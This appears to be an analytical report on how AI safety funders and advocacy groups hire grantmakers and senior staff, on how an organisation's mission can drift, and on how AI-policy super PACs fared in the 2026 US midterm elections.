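The blogger Scott Alexander, who has sometimes worked as a temporary grantmaker, had asked Hazell in April why funders didn't hire more of the bright young people who wanted these jobs. Hazell replied that funders had little trouble attracting them but were short of people with perhaps six or more years of experience who could manage others, set a strategy and build a team. He also said funders were cautious about giving anyone influence over so much money. A manager can check a researcher's paper before it goes out, but a busy one may struggle to check a grantmaker's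 judgement.

Alexander took this to mean that grantmakers had to be senior. Commenting on Muehlhauser's post in May, he complained that organisations begged for applicants, received thousands, and then decided none were suitable. He had stopped encouraging friends to apply, and thought the adverts should state any requirement for experience.

Muehlhauser answered that some roles needed several years of experience, but that general grantmaking jobs often suited people who had just left university. He named four people, including Hazell, whom he had hired at about that stage. Within 18 months they had all "moved tons of money" and contributed to the team's strategy. But he could hire only so many juniors before he needed more experienced managers. Hazell clarified that he didn't think grantmakers had to be senior either, though senior people were a much tighter bottleneck. He added that being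 bright and young wasn't enough, because the job also required skills such as spotting gaps in the field and judging people.

Eighteen months is half of a three-year window, so these four would have been useful in time. But they are a small and unusual group. A reader pointed out in September that all four had been to Harvard or Oxford. The amount of money they moved also doesn't show how much good it did, which can take years to find out. For example, Open Philanthropy's first grant to what became MATS was $250,000 in 2019. The first cohort had five fellows, and the programme now takes around 100 at a time.

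The work has also changed in a way that may favour experience. As their timelines shortened, Muehlhauser's team spent more time identifying gaps in the field and finding founders to fill them, which takes far more staff time per dollar than choosing among applications. Alexander asked why Coefficient Giving couldn't do what the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another AI safety funder, does and hire people for a month or two to give away millions. Muehlhauser replied that almost all of those grants went to people who had applied, and that choosing among applicants takes less time and background knowledge. Someone looking for a founder for a Washington advocacy group would presumably benefit from knowing people in Washington.

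Aaron Scher, who had taken part in the 2022 debate about movement building, wanted evidence that finding founders in this way worked. He thought grantmakers were otherwise in the same position as almost everyone who says they need more staff. Another reader asked why Coefficient Giving didn't offer the job to the runner-up when its first choice declined. Muehlhauser said it sometimes did, but wouldn't hire anyone below its bar, partly because managing people took scarce time. But if $30 million would otherwise sit unspent for a year, a second-choice candidate could do a lot of good even with somewhat worse judgement, as long as the extra grants weren't harmful.

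If a shortage of managers is what limits growth, hiring one experienced manager can increase grantmaking by far more than the grants they make themselves. For example, a manager who can supervise four new grantmakers, each moving $30 million a year, would let the team move another $120 million a year. Some funders have grown quickly. Longview Philanthropy went from four grantmakers to ten in a year, and Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team tripled in the same time.

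### Green-Lowe's criticism of funders' staffing

After the Center for AI Policy lost its funding, Jason Green-Lowe argued that funders couldn't judge advocacy well because so few of their staff had done any. In 2025 he looked up the careers of the people working on AI safety grants at five large funders, including Open Philanthropy and Longview. He counted someone as an expert in political advocacy only if they had several years of full-time work in politics or government, including a job persuading people to adopt a political position.

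He found one clear expert, five borderline cases and ten people with about a year of relevant experience. He counted each borderline case as half an expert and each of the ten others as 15% of one, which gave the equivalent of five experts, compared with 19 people whose background was mainly in research. He thought this imbalance was the most likely reason that funders favoured research over advocacy.

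The count depends on his definitions. He put some recent graduates in the research group because he thought university had shaped how they thought, and he relied on public profiles, which may be incomplete. His organisation had also just lost its funding. A funder that favoured research for other reasons would probably also hire researchers, so the ratio can't show that staffing caused the funding decisions.

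Even so, Green-Lowe's own case illustrates the problem. In its rejection letter, Open Philanthropy mentioned doubts about the Center's "political aptitudes" but didn't explain them. The Center employed people who had worked in Congress for years, and few of the people judging them had. Funders do consult outsiders, but Green-Lowe believed that many of these advisers were new to Washington too, and that grantmakers could ignore their advice without saying why. He praised Open Philanthropy for hiring a political expert in April 2025, shortly after it rejected the Center, and urged it to hire at least two more. He thought such experts were unusually easy to find at the time, because Democrats were out of power and many civil servants were losing their jobs.

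An AI governance grantmaker, speaking anonymously in 2026, gave three reasons for hiring young people instead. First, senior people who already work on AI safety are usually too valuable where they are. Second, experienced people from outside the field don't always work out, while qualities such as commitment and initiative don't depend on age. It is therefore usually better to hire someone young and let them learn. Third, people learn less from doing advocacy than it seems, because they rarely find out which of their actions worked or whether a policy made anyone safer. This grantmaker had also started young, which gave them a reason to defend the practice.

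The third reason weakens the second, because if advocates can't learn from results, neither can a young grantmaker, who is one step further from those results. The third reason is also too broad, because lobbyists do get quick feedback on what can pass. A former lobbyist on a grantmaking team could therefore help judge whether a group can get a bill passed, but would have less of an advantage in judging whether the bill is worth passing.

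### Caleb Watney's appointment

In July 2026, two months after the debate about grantmakers, Coefficient Giving hired Caleb Watney for a new and much more senior post. According to Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026), he oversees its US AI policy work, government relations and Abundance & Growth Fund, which supports economic growth and scientific progress. Muehlhauser had helped recruit Watney to take over US AI policy, and kept AI governance and international policy for his own team.

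In 2022, Watney co-founded the Institute for Progress, a think tank that works on science policy, skilled immigration and AI. Before that he worked at the Progressive Policy Institute, which is close to centrist Democrats, and the free-market R Street Institute. He had therefore worked with people in both parties, so he should be more likely to still have useful contacts after an election. He might be only a borderline expert by Green-Lowe's definition, because he spent much of his career in think tanks, but he has far more experience of Washington policymaking than the graduates Muehlhauser described.

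He also helps with the shortage of managers. Soon after he arrived, he was recruiting grantmakers, operations staff and people to develop new policy projects. If some of these recruits are junior, the funder will have moved towards mixed staffing.

His commitment is harder for an outsider to assess. Coefficient Giving had supported the Institute for Progress from early on, so it had several years to observe his judgement, while most employers have only a few interviews and a written test. But his job covers much more than AI risk. The announcement quotes him on the need for "wise, capable institutions" and doesn't mention catastrophe, though this is weak evidence about his views because such announcements are for a general audience. His two main responsibilities could still conflict. A rule requiring powerful AI models to be tested before release might also delay the scientific progress that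 the Abundance & Growth Fund supports. After five months, it is too early to know how he would handle such a case.

### How an organisation's aims can shift

A group's mission can drift without anyone deciding to change it. Suppose the AI policy group makes the former official its policy director. The founders want a law requiring safety tests for the most powerful models, but no legislator will sponsor it. A bill against AI-generated fake images already has thirty sponsors. The official puts half the team on that bill, thinking that a success would make legislators take the group more seriously, and the bill passes.

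For the next vacancy, the official chooses a former colleague who is very good at consumer protection. Consumer organizations become the group's closest allies and ask for help with their next bill. A donor who worries about fake images offers a grant. After two years, one person in ten still works on safety tests, although everyone would say the group exists to prevent catastrophe. Each step had a sensible reason, so a colleague who objected to any of them would have sounded unreasonable.

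This kind of drift takes time. Suppose a group of ten fully committed people replaces two of them each year with recruits who give 70% of their work to the mission. The share of the group's work that serves the mission falls to 82% after three years and 70% after five. Over the first three years the group loses about 9% of its useful work, less than it would lose by leaving one post empty. Someone with short timelines therefore has less reason to worry about gradual drift than someone building an institution to last for decades. Fast growth is riskier, because if the same group added ten such recruits in a single year, the share would fall to 85% by the end of that year. This risk makes Watney's first hires important, since they may choose many of the later ones.

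It can be hard for outsiders to tell whether an organization is drifting from its mission or making a tactical choice. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller funder, told Green-Lowe that the Center for AI Policy seemed to be confusing unreliable AI with AI that could kill everyone. The manager worried that the Center had given up a clear message in exchange for political influence, or soon would. Green-Lowe pointed to three recent articles in which the Center had discussed the risk to humanity's survival, and he defended also mentioning smaller risks to congressional staff. A funder would have needed to see how the Center's staff spent their time to know which of them was right.

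### Weak commitment and unfamiliar vocabulary

In June 2026 a rejected applicant for Coefficient Giving's grantmaking jobs posted the funder's email under Muehlhauser's appeal. More than 1,500 people had applied, although Muehlhauser had said in May the funder was extending the deadline because of "insufficient applications". According to the email, candidates stood out if they had already had meaningful contact with AI safety, biosecurity or a related field and could give a specific reason why the work mattered. Good project proposals and clear reasoning in a short written assignment also helped.

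The first of these criteria combines knowledge of the field with motivation, and people can have one without the other. Someone who has spent two years at AI safety events may know the right terms but mainly want an interesting job. A public health official who has worked through several epidemics may care deeply about preventing a catastrophe but never have heard the phrase "existential risk". The 2026 interviews with employers suggested that some hiring managers confuse knowledge with motivation. Some candidates may also share an organisation's aims but dislike its working habits, such as explaining the reasoning behind every decision in great detail.

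Asking people about their motives doesn't solve this. Hazell needed to pay his rent, and he still went on to another AI safety funder, the Astralis Foundation. Giving candidates a decision in which the mission conflicts with something else, described in ordinary language, would probably be more useful. For example, a senator might offer to sponsor a weak bill if the group stops supporting a stronger one in public. Candidates could still guess what the employer wants to hear, but learning the vocabulary wouldn't be enough.

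Employers also disagree about whether to look for commitment or competence first. Some look for commitment first because they think they can teach a recruit about the field but can't make someone care about the mission. They expect skilled recruits without much commitment to make poor choices when the mission conflicts with popularity or a career. Others look for competence first because they think hardly anyone would apply to a small field with modest salaries unless they cared about it, so testing for commitment mostly turns away good people. They expect committed recruits without professional skills to do the work badly, for instance by sending a proposal to the wrong committee.

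The argument about modest salaries is weaker for senior posts at large funders, where the pay could attract people for other reasons.

Nobody has tested these predictions. A large funder could test them by hiring some people who score well on commitment but less well on skill, and some with the opposite profile. Two years later, assessors who didn't know the scores could judge each person's grants. The groups would be small and some grants would take more than two years to show results, so the test would detect only a large difference.

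Both predictions may be correct, in which case the better approach depends on the job. Commitment probably matters most for someone who decides where money goes or which bills to support, while skill matters more for someone who has to get a particular bill through Congress.

### Professional leaders in the abortion-rights movement

Sociologists have argued about a similar problem in social movements for more than a century. Kleidman (1994), in *Volunteer Activism and Professionalism in Social Movement Organizations*, describes the classic theory, which draws on Max Weber and Robert Michels. According to this theory, paid leaders become cautious because they want their organisation to survive, want to avoid angering powerful people, and have careers to protect. The organisation then avoids tactics that need mass participation, and ordinary members lose influence.

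In 1988 the sociologist Suzanne Staggenborg used documents and interviews to compare many organisations in the US abortion-rights movement and study how professional leaders had affected it. According to *Organizations, External Resources, and Professionalization*, a university reading list on social movements, one of her main findings was that entrepreneurs start movement organisations and professionals stabilise them.

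The largest group, NARAL, is an example of the second part. After the Supreme Court legalised abortion nationwide in Roe v. Wade in 1973, many supporters saw less reason to stay active. *Movement and Countermovement Mobilization in the US Abortion Conflict* cites Staggenborg's finding that NARAL became more professional and more formally organised, which helped it keep going and use lobbying and lawsuits. Contrary to the classic theory, professionals also helped volunteers. Kleidman reports that in the groups Staggenborg studied, training and coordination by professionals made volunteers more effective and kept them active for longer.

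According to *Organizational Dominance and its Consequences* (2012), professionalisation helped movements such as this one to survive, but it was associated with less innovation in tactics and strategy. Innovation was more associated with independent activists, who were common on the anti-abortion side. The abortion-rights movement had won its greatest victory before NARAL professionalised. *The Pro-Choice Movement* (Staggenborg, 1995) traces how a small group of activists built on the momentum of other 1960s movements to get abortion legalised.

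It is hard to know how much of the movement's survival was due to professionals, because attacks by opponents also brought in supporters during the same years. Survival also didn't protect what the movement had won, since NARAL was still operating when the Supreme Court overturned Roe in 2022.

Kleidman uses "professional" to mean a paid leader, with or without special skills or qualifications. By that definition, a 23-year-old grantmaker is as much a professional as a former official. The research is therefore better evidence about the effects of people making a living from a cause than about the effects of hiring experienced outsiders.

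Later research suggests that drift towards caution is far from inevitable. Kleidman studied three American peace campaigns between 1936 and 1986, and had been active in one of them. In each campaign, paid staff encouraged some kinds of volunteering, discouraged some and took over others. He also cites an earlier study in which paid leaders tended to be more radical than the volunteers.

Donors can also cause drift. According to Kleidman, the sociologists Jenkins and Eckert claim that wealthy donors responded to the civil rights movement by funding moderate, professional organisations instead of more radical grassroots groups, which made the movement as a whole more moderate. An AI policy group that screened every recruit for commitment could still change direction if its main donor's priorities changed.

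Staggenborg's findings suggest that a group with three years to work has more reason to hire professionals for lobbying than for stability, since it doesn't need to last for decades. The loss of new tactics could be more serious. For example, an experienced parliamentary lobbyist might have removed the word "extinction" from the statement that won ControlAI its supporters.

Committed people and experienced people don't have to work in the same organisation. *Replacing Members with Managers* (2011) examined peace, women's and human rights groups in the United States and found that professional advocacy groups without members had not displaced membership groups. The number of membership groups affected how many professional groups people founded, because membership groups gave professional advocacy a base. In AI policy, committed activists could build support for a law while experienced lobbyists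 in another organisation worked on its wording.

### Limiting drift and gaining allies

An employer who wants a veteran's skills but doubts their commitment can limit the veteran's authority. A former official, for example, could lobby for bills that colleagues have chosen, without setting the agenda or hiring staff. A commenter who had run a small AI safety group thought such limits would work for specialists such as accountants, but that for other roles it could be awkward to hire someone and then restrict their promotion. Another organisation might also hire the person because of their AI safety experience, for a job that does need commitment. Many former officials would probably refuse a senior job with no say over strategy.

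Trial projects are another option. One reader of Muehlhauser's post suggested letting more people make very small grants and giving the best of them larger budgets over time. This would let experienced outsiders prove themselves without leaving their jobs. But assessing a part-time grantmaker's judgement takes about as long as assessing a full-time one's, and the funder gets much less work in return. A trial also reveals more about skill than about commitment, because a serious conflict between the mission and other aims may not come up in two months.

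A board can remind a director what the organisation is for, but it typically meets a few times a year and sees plans and budgets, while drift happens in everyday choices. It would learn more from a yearly account of how staff divided their time between catastrophic risk and other things.

Written criteria could help a funder in a similar way. Green-Lowe wanted grantmakers to score every application against published criteria and explain any exception. He proposed this mainly to reduce bias towards research, but it would also make drift easier to see, because grantmakers would have to either keep explaining exceptions or change the criteria openly. One grantmaker objected that applicants would aim for a high score instead of the real goal, for example by arranging hundreds of pointless meetings. Green-Lowe replied that funders could also score the quality of meetings and could still override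 the total score.

Some employers may see a recruit's wider priorities as an advantage. Watney's work on immigration and science gives him reasons to talk to officials who would have little interest in a group that only discussed extinction. Critics also find it harder to portray a staff with varied views as a front for effective altruism, an accusation that became a real problem for Horizon and others.

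In the worked example, the senior hire's other priorities reduce the group's useful work by 0.9 units a year. If the group also had six committed colleagues who each did 1.5 units a year, the senior hire would make up for that loss by bringing in allies who made the colleagues' work 10% more effective. But the allies would want something in return. Consumer groups that helped with a bill on safety tests, for example, would expect help with their own bills, and the time spent on those would reduce the 10% gain.

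## Former members of Congress in the 2026 elections

Coefficient Giving helps fund Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a Washington advocacy group whose president, Brad Carson, is a former Democratic congressman. In November 2025, Carson and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman, launched Public First, a network of political committees that backs candidates who favour AI safeguards. The midterm elections were less than a year away, so Public First needed leaders who could start at once.

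### Who founded ARI and Public First

Carson represented Oklahoma in the House until 2005. He later held senior posts at the Pentagon under President Obama and became president of the University of Tulsa in 2021, according to *Brad Carson* by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). He founded ARI in late 2023 with Eric Gastfriend, who had run a digital health start-up.

Several of the people below them were senior too. An earlier version of Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Team* lists Doug Calidas, a former chief of staff to Senator Amy Klobuchar, as head of government affairs. The director of policy, Chris Borges, had been a think tank fellow and a product manager at a software company. ARI has also used outside lobbyists, including a former chief of staff to Senator Joe Manchin and a former White House liaison to the House, according to ProPublica's *Lobbying by Americans for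 Responsible Innovation*, which draws on official disclosures. ARI also hires policy analysts with two or three years of experience, but it has more senior people than most groups of its kind could afford.

Stewart represented Utah until 2023, so his contacts in Congress were much more recent than Carson's. Public First also had a leader from each party, which gave it some protection against losing contacts when power changed hands.

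Public First has two super PACs. Jobs and Democracy supports Democrats, and Defending Our Values supports Republicans. A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections, but it can't coordinate with the candidates it supports and must report its donors and spending to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). The network also includes a nonprofit, Public First Action, which campaigns on policy.

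Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026, less than three months after the group's launch. On the same day, the group began advertising for Republicans, including Senator Marsha Blackburn, and it planned to back 30 to 50 candidates from both parties, as Wilkins (2026) reported in *Anthropic gives $20 million to group pushing for AI regulations*. By the end of June, it had raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

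Anthropic gave Public First Action another $20 million in July. Anthropic (2026) said both gifts were for public education and policy work and could not be used to influence any candidate's election. The condition may matter less than it appears to, because a group with $40 million for education can spend more of its other money on elections. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also gave $1 million that the condition didn't cover.

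Carson's two organisations have different rules about taking money from companies. ARI takes none, according to the Longterm Wiki, which lists the Omidyar Network and Inclusive Abundance Action among ARI's other main funders. About a quarter of the money Public First Action had raised by the end of June came from a company its policies would regulate. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) treats Anthropic and OpenAI as parts of one industry, whose companies and leading figures gave more than $180 million to political groups before the midterms.

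### The industry's network

Leading the Future, the main opponent, launched in August 2025. It supports light regulation and a single national law on AI that overrides state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also among the largest donors.

Leading the Future also had experienced leaders. Zac Moffatt had run digital campaigning for Mitt Romney's 2012 presidential bid, and Josh Vlasto had worked for Senator Chuck Schumer and Governor Andrew Cuomo. Vlasto had also advised Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent heavily in 2024 and became a model for the AI groups. Like Public First, Leading the Future set up a separate arm for each party, so a bipartisan campaign didn't require two former members of Congress.

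Birnbaum reports in *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety* that Leading the Future started with around $100 million and planned to spend $125 million in 2026. It had the larger budget, but its side spent less on candidates for Congress. Gage (2026) reports in *The AI Factions*, using FEC records up to 6 November, that industry super PACs had spent $27.9 million supporting or opposing candidates, while safety groups and populist critics of the industry had spent $44.4 million. Leading the Future had more than $20 million left after the election. Another tracker puts the two sides' combined spending at $79 million, probably because it counts a slightly different set of groups.

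### Contests in which the two sides met

The most expensive contest was the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district in June. One candidate, state assembly member Alex Bores, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's law on the safety of the most advanced AI models. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found from FEC records that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries across the country, including $21.3 million (42%) to support or oppose Bores.

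The table shows this race and two from the general election in November. In the North Carolina race, Guardrails Alliance opposed Leading the Future's candidate. Guardrails Alliance gets money from AI workers and teachers' unions and is separate from Public First.

| Contest | Industry side | Safety or populist side | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th, Democratic primary | Over $8.1 million against Bores | About $15 million for Bores | Bores came second |
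| Florida 25th | Backed Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat | Backed Scott Singer, a Republican | Moskowitz won |
| North Carolina 1st | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout, a Republican, in her primary | $612,000 against Buckhout in the general election | Buckhout lost |

Public First spent nearly twice as much as Leading the Future on its largest contest and lost. But Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future kept an author of an AI law out of Congress, but another supporter of AI rules won instead.

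The attack on Bores may have helped Public First raise money. About a quarter of its $80 million arrived in the last ten days of June, around the primary, and its organisers said donors were reacting to the industry's spending against candidates who wanted regulation.

In Florida, Public First backed a Republican in a very good year for Democrats. Leading the Future backed the Democrat, whose win was one of the group's few successes outside safe seats.

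In the general election, it spent the most on South Carolina's Senate race, where it supported the Republican candidate, Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and beat her. Gage found $3.2 million of spending on Graham in FEC records, while press reports put the total at $4.8 million.

### The verdict after the election

The day after the election, Hashim wrote in Transformer, a publication about AI policy, that safety groups had "won big" and industry groups had failed (*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, 2026). Hashim expected members of Congress to fear industry money less as a result, and thought strong AI legislation had become much more likely.

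Hashim also cautioned that AI didn't seem to have decided people's votes, except in some local races and ballot measures. In an exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But more of them said the same of other issues, including government corruption, the cost of living and the war with Iran (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #85*). A voter can call many issues major, so the 56% doesn't mean that AI changed how more than half of them voted.

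Five of the nine Public First candidates Gage lists won, so "won big" is a generous description of that group in particular. All four Democrats won: Manny Rutinel in Colorado, Brian Poindexter in Ohio, Bob Brooks in Pennsylvania, and Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, in San Francisco. Four of the five Republicans lost. The exception was Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, and a crypto super PAC had spent $13.5 million opposing his rival.

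Observers also disagree about how badly Leading the Future did. It lost in South Carolina, North Carolina's 1st district and Montana's 1st. Gage counted these as the three competitive races it had entered, while Hashim counted only South Carolina.

### Whether senior leaders made the difference

The November results seem to reflect the candidates' parties more than any victory by two former members of Congress over the AI industry. Gage names thirteen candidates whom one of the two networks supported in November, leaving out Leading the Future's safe seats. All five Democrats won and seven of the eight Republicans lost, whichever network had backed them. Someone who knew only the candidates' parties could have predicted twelve of the thirteen results.

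Democrats gained more than 40 House seats and won Senate races in conservative states such as Kansas and South Carolina. Public First had the same two leaders, donors and policies for both parties, but the Democrats it backed did far better than the Republicans. If Carson and Stewart's experience had a large effect on who won, the swing towards the Democrats outweighed it in the Republicans' races.

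A primary is a cleaner test because every candidate belongs to the same party, so a national swing can't explain the result. Public First lost the New York primary despite spending more. It also spent $960,000 helping Rhett Marques win a Republican primary in Alabama, but he lost to a Democrat in November, even though the state had redrawn the district to favour Republicans. Leading the Future helped Buckhout and Graham win their primaries. So both networks could help a candidate win a nomination, or at least pick one who was going to win anyway.

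A committee can also look more powerful than it is by backing candidates who are already likely to win. Fairshake said that about 92% of its candidates had won in 2026, but *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows that it won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite and only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future similarly spent most of its general election money on safe seats. According to Sledge, only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October, so the midterms tested their ability to change a result in only a few places.

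The groups with the highest win rates weren't led by former members of Congress. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together campaigned against ten candidates in the general election, and all ten lost. Rob Flaherty, one of Tomorrow Together's leaders, had worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign. Nearly all of the targets were Republicans, and Gage warns that it is hard to separate the effect of the groups' money from that of the national swing, so the win rates are weak evidence that campaign staff lead such groups better than former legislators do.

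A fairer test would compare each candidate's result with those of similar candidates in similar districts. If Republicans with Public First's support had lost by four points while comparable Republicans lost by seven, the support might have been worth about three points, even though all the supported candidates would count as losses in the win rate. It would still be hard to tell how much of that difference came from Public First's leaders and how much from its money.

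Public opinion had also turned against the industry for reasons that had little to do with either network. Voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a campaign finance watchdog, told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people disliked data centres and the prospect of losing their jobs to AI. The industry's groups cut their spending after the primaries, and Sledge suggests that the New York contest especially had made them want less attention. That would be a success for Public First that its win rate doesn't measure, but hostility to data centres might have led the groups to cut back anyway.

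The case for senior leaders is stronger for setting up the campaign. Public First had a major donor and was running advertisements within three months, and it had $80 million within about seven. The Center for AI Policy needed far less money but ran out in 2025. A company would presumably feel safer giving $20 million to a new organisation if it knew the people in charge, and Republican candidates would be more willing to accept help from a group that a former Republican congressman helped start.

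But this comparison overstates how much seniority helped. The Center closed before Leading the Future existed, and donors gave more readily once they had an opponent to worry about. Anthropic had its own reasons to support regulation, and people who worked there were also giving money. Leading the Future raised at least as much without a former member of Congress leading it. Carson had also worked at ARI for two years, so Public First could build on that work when it started in November 2025.

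An election campaign is also unusual because it has a fixed date and most of the work is raising money and buying advertising, which money can speed up a great deal. An experienced leader can hire consultants to make the advertisements, but drafting a bill and getting it through several committees depends more on staff who understand AI. Public First's speed is therefore good evidence for hiring senior people to launch a campaign, but weaker evidence for staffing a policy team with them.

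### What they campaigned on

Neither of Carson's organisations presents catastrophic risk as its only concern. *Steering AI Policy in the Right Direction*, from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), lists current harms, national security and emerging risks, without ranking them. The Longterm Wiki includes catastrophic risk among ARI's subjects. ARI's advisory board includes Stuart Russell, a computer scientist known for warning that people could lose control of AI.

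According to Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026), Public First Action's priorities in February 2026 were more public transparency from AI companies, export controls on AI chips, and rules for high risks from AI. The group also opposed overriding state laws unless a strong federal standard replaced them.

These policies could all help prevent a catastrophe. The last one would protect SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which cover the most advanced models. But a candidate could support them all because of job losses, fraud or competition with China, without believing that AI might escape human control. Anthropic (2026) gave reasons for its first donation that were closer to the concerns of people who fear catastrophe. It mentioned AI that helps produce dangerous weapons and AI that acts against its users' intentions and outside their control.

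A broad list helps a group that wants support in both parties. ControlAI won British lawmakers' support for its statement on extinction one at a time, in private briefings, while Public First needed policies that candidates could defend to a large electorate within months. ARI's scope had been broad from the start, so it would be too harsh to call this mission drift. A donor who cares mainly about catastrophe should still discount some of the work, as the worked example does for the senior hire.

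The new Congress will show how large the discount should be. Hashim expects it to pass a bill in early 2027 requiring testing and government approval of the most powerful models. That would be a major success for people worried about catastrophe, little more than a year after Public First's launch. President Trump would still have to sign the bill, which Hashim thinks is more likely than before but not guaranteed.

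Voters may want AI policies other than safety testing. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) argue in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* that Democrats need AI policies that make a difference to people's daily lives before the 2028 election. A limit on data centres or help for people who lose their jobs could do that. A test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon would be almost invisible to voters if it worked, so Carson and Stewart may have to persuade the legislators they supported to spend time on it anyway.
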